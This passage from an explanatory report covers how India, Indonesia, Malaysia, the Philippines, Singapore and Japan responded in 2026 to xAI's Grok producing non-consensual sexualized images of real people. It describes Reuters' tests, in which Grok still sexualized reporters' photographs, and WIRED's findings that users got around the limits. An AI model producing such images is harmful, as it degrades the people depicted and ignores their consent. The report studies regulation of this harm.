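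The first batch began on the day of X's announcement, so some of those requests may have reached Grok before the new limits took full effect. That can't explain the results of the second batch, two weeks later. The success rate was lower by then, but with so few requests the drop could be chance, and X and xAI would not tell Reuters whether they had changed anything in between. The refusals are also hard to attribute to a deliberate safeguard. Sometimes Grok returned a generic error or a picture of somebody else, and it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven cases.

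Reuters also tried identical or nearly identical requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. Kompas had obtained a bikini edit from Gemini earlier in January, so Google's filter was not completely reliable. But Reuters' reporters had made the lack of consent explicit, and Grok handled such requests very differently from its rivals.

These results do not show that X misled Fahmi. Nobody in the experiment was in Malaysia or Indonesia, where X may have applied a stricter geoblock. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so Grok could have been refusing pornography while still making bikini pictures. They were also using the chatbot, not Grok's public account on X, where they found that X had largely stopped the flood of sexualized pictures.

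The London requests raise doubt about the geoblock. A British lawyer told Reuters that people who create non-consensual sexualized images in Britain can face prosecution, yet Grok made them for a user in London. Either Britain was not on X's unpublished list, the geoblock did not cover how the reporters used Grok, or it failed. Any of these should have worried regulators in Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur who were relying on the same mechanism. Reuters finished its second batch five days after Malaysia had restored Grok and four days before Indonesia announced its return.

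### After the restorations

In June, the magazine WIRED still found dozens of sexualized images and videos made with Grok Imagine, including some of celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some were stylised and others looked like photographs. Users had learned to get around the restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. Some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it, and X removed several posts. Unlike Reuters' tests, WIRED's examples do not give a failure rate, and they come from Grok's users worldwide, but they show that people could still make this material months after X had assured both governments about its safeguards. Canada's privacy commissioner, in preliminary findings released at about that time, had yet to see evidence that the new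 limits worked.

As of early December 2026, there is no known record that Komdigi or MCMC published a later check of Grok or blocked it again. Both remained active on related issues. In September, Meutya was pressing X about children's accounts. The company had locked 250,000 accounts belonging to Indonesians under 16, out of a projected seven million or so, as Wisesa (2026) reported in *Menkomdigi*. In November, Fahmi said that 13,883 deepfake items had been removed and 61 cases of AI misuse were under investigation, according to The Star's *13,883 deepfake content items removed, 61 cases of AI misuse being probed* (2026). Those totals cover deepfakes and AI misuse in general, so they do not show how Grok would respond today to a user in Kuala Lumpur who uploaded a classmate's photograph.

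## What did India, the Philippines and other Asian governments do?

India acted before either Indonesia or Malaysia. On 2 January its government wrote to X and threatened to remove the company's legal protection, but did not threaten to block it. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block within about a week. Singapore and Japan pressed X for improvements but did not block Grok.

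### India: a threat to X's safe harbour

Officials at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology were concerned about Grok's image editing before the flood of sexualized pictures. On 31 December they called in senior executives from X's Indian team, who showed them how the editing prompts worked. X maintained that users' prompts, not the AI acting independently, produced most of the objectionable content. The officials did not accept this, according to Storyboard18's *India issues formal notice to X over alleged misuse of Grok AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper Mint.

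Two days later the ministry sent a formal letter to X's chief compliance officer in India. The full text appears in *'Grave violation of dignity'*. The ministry directed X to:

- review Grok's technology, procedures and governance, including how it processes prompts and handles images, so that it would not generate or facilitate nudity or sexualized content "in any form whatsoever"
- suspend or terminate accounts that broke X's rules
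- remove unlawful material without spoiling the evidence
- report within 72 hours on what it had done
- keep up compliance that the government could audit

The demand for a review directly addressed Grok's design, which Malaysia's regulator later accused X of neglecting. It was also so broad that, taken literally, it would have ruled out consensual adult pictures, although the ministry was complaining about users who degraded women.

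The ministry relied on the Information Technology Act 2000 and the IT Rules 2021. The rules require large platforms to use automated tools or similar measures against obscene material and to remove sexual images of a person within 24 hours of that person's complaint. The ministry also listed criminal laws on obscenity, privacy, the indecent representation of women and sexual offences against children.

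Section 79 of the Act gives platforms safe harbour only if they meet their duties under the rules, and the ministry warned that X would lose it if it failed to meet them. Without that defence, prosecutors could pursue X itself over an obscene picture that a user had posted. X would not automatically be fined or convicted, because prosecutors would still have to prove an offence. Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026) reports that L. Murugan, a junior minister, gave Parliament much the same account of the law in August. X's staff were also at risk, because the rules make the chief compliance officer personally liable if the platform fails to comply, and the ministry threatened action against its "responsible officers".

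The threat is hard to apply to Grok because, as with Indonesia's safe harbour, it is doubtful that the pictures count as users' material. If a court treated them as the companies' own work, X would have had no protection for them to lose. The threat would then have mattered mainly for everything else on X, and the ministry did not say whether it meant to go that far.

X asked for more time, and the ministry moved the deadline from 5 January to 5 p.m. on 7 January. X then insisted that it was "in compliance" with Indian law and pointed to its policy against sharing intimate images without consent. "They have not given us specifics," a senior official said, according to The Hindu's *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026). Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* describes a second notice, in which the ministry asked which technical safeguards would stop Grok from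 making such pictures. Malaysia's regulator had almost the same exchange with X that week, and X answered both governments' questions about the software mostly by discussing users and removals.

On 11 January unnamed government sources told the Press Trust of India that X had "accepted its mistake" and would not allow obscene imagery in future. They said about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked and over 600 accounts deleted, according to Deccan Herald's *Grok AI obscene content* (2026). The admission is second-hand and seems inconsistent with X's public position that users were to blame. The removals were also small, since Grok made 3,500 sexualized images in about half an hour at the rate the researcher Genevieve Oh measured in early January. Still, the promise came three days before X tightened Grok's editing worldwide, so India's letter, like the blocks and the Western investigations,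 may have helped cause that change.

No known record shows that India blocked Grok or acted on its threat. Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, saw the ministry's tone as unusually measured; in one earlier dispute, it had sent law enforcement officials to deliver notices. Sinha linked the change to the Trump administration's opposition to regulating AI and online content, and to Musk's political connections. The extended deadline and the second notice are consistent with that explanation. But the first letter was stern, threatening X, its officers and its users with legal consequences "without any further notice". The ministry may also have stopped because X had promised what it wanted.

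On 10 February the ministry amended the IT Rules to cover AI-generated content. Platforms must now label such material and remove unlawful content within three hours after it is flagged, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). The ministry had already consulted on a draft in October 2025, as the industry body DSCI (2026) notes, and no known official statement links the final rules to the Grok case, despite their timing. In August the government again threatened to withhold safe harbour, telling Meta that the protection would not cover violations involving child sexual abuse material, according to The New Indian Express' *‘Safe harbour won’t cover CSAM violations’: Centre tells Meta* (2026).

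### The Philippines: a block after X had changed Grok

Henry Aguda, head of the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology, announced on 15 January that the country would block Grok, hours after X announced its worldwide limits. Renato Paraiso of the Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, an agency under the department, said the limits made no difference. "We cannot make decisions based on announcements," he told AFP, according to SpaceDaily's *Philippines says plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026).

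On 16 January, the DICT and the CICC sent a formal request to the National Telecommunications Commission (NTC), which ordered internet providers to cut access to Grok. Some accounts date the block to the announcement on the 15th, but the DICT gives the 16th. The DICT sent conflicting messages that day. In one statement, it spoke of working with other agencies to "assess possible regulatory measures", which suggested that no decision had been made.

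By that afternoon, customers of the provider Globe who tried to open Grok's website got a security error. Grok still worked inside X, as it did under the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). BitPinas also describes connection errors for people using Grok in X's mobile app, so access there may have been patchy.

The DICT acted as a precaution and had no recorded local case involving Grok. Aguda said the president had told officials to "act ahead" of potential public harm. Paraiso acknowledged that Grok might not yet be popular in the Philippines, but argued that people could use it to make child pornography, as they had elsewhere. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reports both arguments. Acting before the first victim appears has some merit, because nobody can reliably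 recall a picture once it has spread. But the same reasoning would justify blocking almost any image generator with weak filters. Malaysia, by contrast, could cite complaints and two inadequate replies from X.

The agencies cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, which sets prison terms for cybersex and child pornography offences. These penalties apply to people convicted in court and don't authorize the government to block a service. The Act originally contained a blocking power, but the Philippine Supreme Court struck it down in 2014 because it let the Department of Justice cut off material without a court's approval. In practice, the order therefore probably relied on the NTC's authority over internet providers.

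xAI had already contacted Aguda to arrange a meeting by the day the block took effect, as GMA News' *DICT* reported. On 21 January the CICC announced that it would lift the ban. According to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI after xAI issues safety pledge* (2026), xAI had promised to disable features that people could use to make deepfakes and to exclude pornography altogether. Paraiso described the pledge even more broadly, saying that Grok "will no longer allow any content manipulation."

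Sources disagree about when the block ended. The DICT's later statement gives 21 January, as does Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). But that day Aguda told reporters that the government would unblock Grok "once we are satisfied", according to the Daily Tribune (2026), and the CICC expected another meeting with xAI to settle the timetable. The DICT publicly confirmed on Friday 23 January that the block had been lifted, according to the Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026). The official decision seems to date from the 21st, though users may have regained access later. Even if the block ended on the 23rd, it was the shortest of the three.

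"We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," Paraiso said. But the DICT based its conclusion on information from xAI, and no published test is known. The DICT also now described the safeguards more narrowly, as "tighter restrictions on prompts involving real individuals" rather than a ban on all manipulation. A week later, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain were still getting Grok to sexualize their photographs, so if xAI kept the broader promise, it did not do so worldwide.

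### Singapore and Japan: requests without a block

Singapore's Code of Practice for Online Safety already required designated social media services, including X, to curb the spread of harmful content. On 20 January, the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, said it was in talks with X about non-consensual intimate images (Koh, 2026, *S'pore in talks with X*, The Straits Times).

He Ting Ru, a Singaporean member of Parliament, asked how many police reports people had filed about sexualized deepfakes on Grok, how many cases had led to directions against X, and whether the government would consider a ban. In its written answer of 3 February, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information said there had been no police reports as of January. It mentioned no directions and did not respond to the question about a ban. It noted that X had stopped Grok's account from producing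 images of women and children in revealing clothing (MDDI, 2026). That was broadly true of the account, but Reuters had just shown that the chatbot itself would still produce them. The absence of police reports, like Malaysia's 17 complaints, is weak evidence of how many victims there were.

Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister responsible for AI strategy, said on 16 January that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp for immediate improvements and had received no reply, according to The Star's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She said the government would examine legal measures if nothing changed. Bernama reported that one possibility was formal guidance under Japan's AI law.

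### Which approach worked best?

| Country | Main action in January | Law or code cited | Response or outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | Letter to X on the 2nd | IT Act 2000 and IT Rules 2021 | Promise to comply; about 3,500 items blocked and over 600 accounts deleted, according to government sources |
| Indonesia | Block on the 10th | Regulation 5/2020 | Written commitments; conditional return on 1 February |
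| Malaysia | Block on the 11th | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Meeting and documents; block lifted on the 23rd |
| Philippines | Block on the 16th | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 | Pledge from xAI; official lifting date of the 21st |
| Singapore | Talks, confirmed on the 20th | Code of Practice for Online Safety | Talks continuing in February |
| Japan | Request, disclosed on the 16th | AI law, for possible guidance | No reply from X by the 16th |

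India's approach was the quickest to start, and in one respect it reached further than a block, because it put pressure on X over pictures that Grok posted inside the social network, where the blocks were weakest. Ordinary users lost nothing. But carrying out the threat would have meant prosecuting X, probably slowly and with an uncertain result. A block takes effect within a day or so and gives the company a reason to negotiate, because only the government can end it.

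xAI and X seem to have paid more attention to governments that could hurt them. On 16 January xAI was seeking a meeting in Manila, while X had not yet answered Japan's request. This comparison covers only one day, and Japan may have sent its request only shortly before. But it fits what happened in Malaysia, where X's representatives came to the minister's office only after the block.

Results are harder to compare because X's changes of 14 January applied worldwide. People in Singapore got the new limits on Grok's account without their government blocking or threatening anything. The three blocking governments obtained additional promises, but no published tests show whether their citizens ended up any safer than Singapore's.

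### Did religion explain the blocks?

In *Grok*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano (2026) argues that the governments of Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had political incentives to act and cared about their global reputations. They also had experience of blocking services over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and therefore had laws and procedures that they could quickly apply to Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities and most Filipinos are Catholic, but Trajano considers religious conservatism too simple an explanation for the three blocks because other religious societies faced similar harms and did not act as aggressively.

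The Philippine case supports her point about experience. Globe's error page matched those from earlier NTC blocks of unregistered cryptocurrency exchanges. In October 2025, the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (2025) described two recent requests from the country's intellectual property office to block sites that streamed Filipino films illegally. This experience helps explain how the NTC could act on Grok in less than a day.

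It does not explain why the government wanted to block Grok. India doesn't fit Trajano's explanation well, because it had plenty of experience from blocking TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, yet it left Grok running. Political incentives might explain the difference, if Sinha is right that India was wary of a quarrel with Washington, but they can be made to fit almost any decision after the event. The evidence that reputation mattered is also thin. Aguda said the Philippines' safeguards could serve as a reference beyond the country, but he was talking about restoring Grok, not about why he had blocked it.

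Trajano's account explains the speed of the blocks better than the motives for them. Her comparison with other religious societies shows that religion alone does not produce a block, but it does not rule out religion as a factor in these ones. Officials in all three countries spoke of dignity, safety and the protection of women and children, and Trajano takes this as evidence that they were not regulating morals. Yet Indonesia's regulation forbids pornography even if the person pictured consented, and xAI's pledge to the Philippines covered all pornography. Religious attitudes may also have helped create the experience she describes, since a government with devout voters has more reason to spend years blocking pornography.

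### Would a regional approach have been better?

Trajano also warned that separate national bans could fragment regulation. Companies would face different rules in each country, and people in countries with weaker safeguards would be less protected. Bans might also push users toward workarounds or less regulated services. She wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to agree on principles for AI-generated sexual abuse, deepfakes and child protection. ASEAN could build on its existing declaration on protecting children from online exploitation. She also proposed that AI providers assess risks, build safety into image tools, remove harmful material quickly and talk to regulators before entering a market.

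X's geoblock is the best evidence for her warning. It stops Grok from making certain pictures only in places where they are illegal, so a woman's protection depends partly on the law in the requester's country. But X's limit on editing through Grok's account applied everywhere, and it came after nearly two weeks of pressure from governments that had not agreed on a common position. Waiting for agreement might have delayed Indonesia's block without making it more effective.

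Coordination would have been more useful when the governments were deciding whether Grok was safe enough to return. Between 21 January and 1 February, regulators in Manila, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta each judged the same company's assurances about the same software. They could have agreed on a list of requests that Grok had to refuse and tested them from all three countries.
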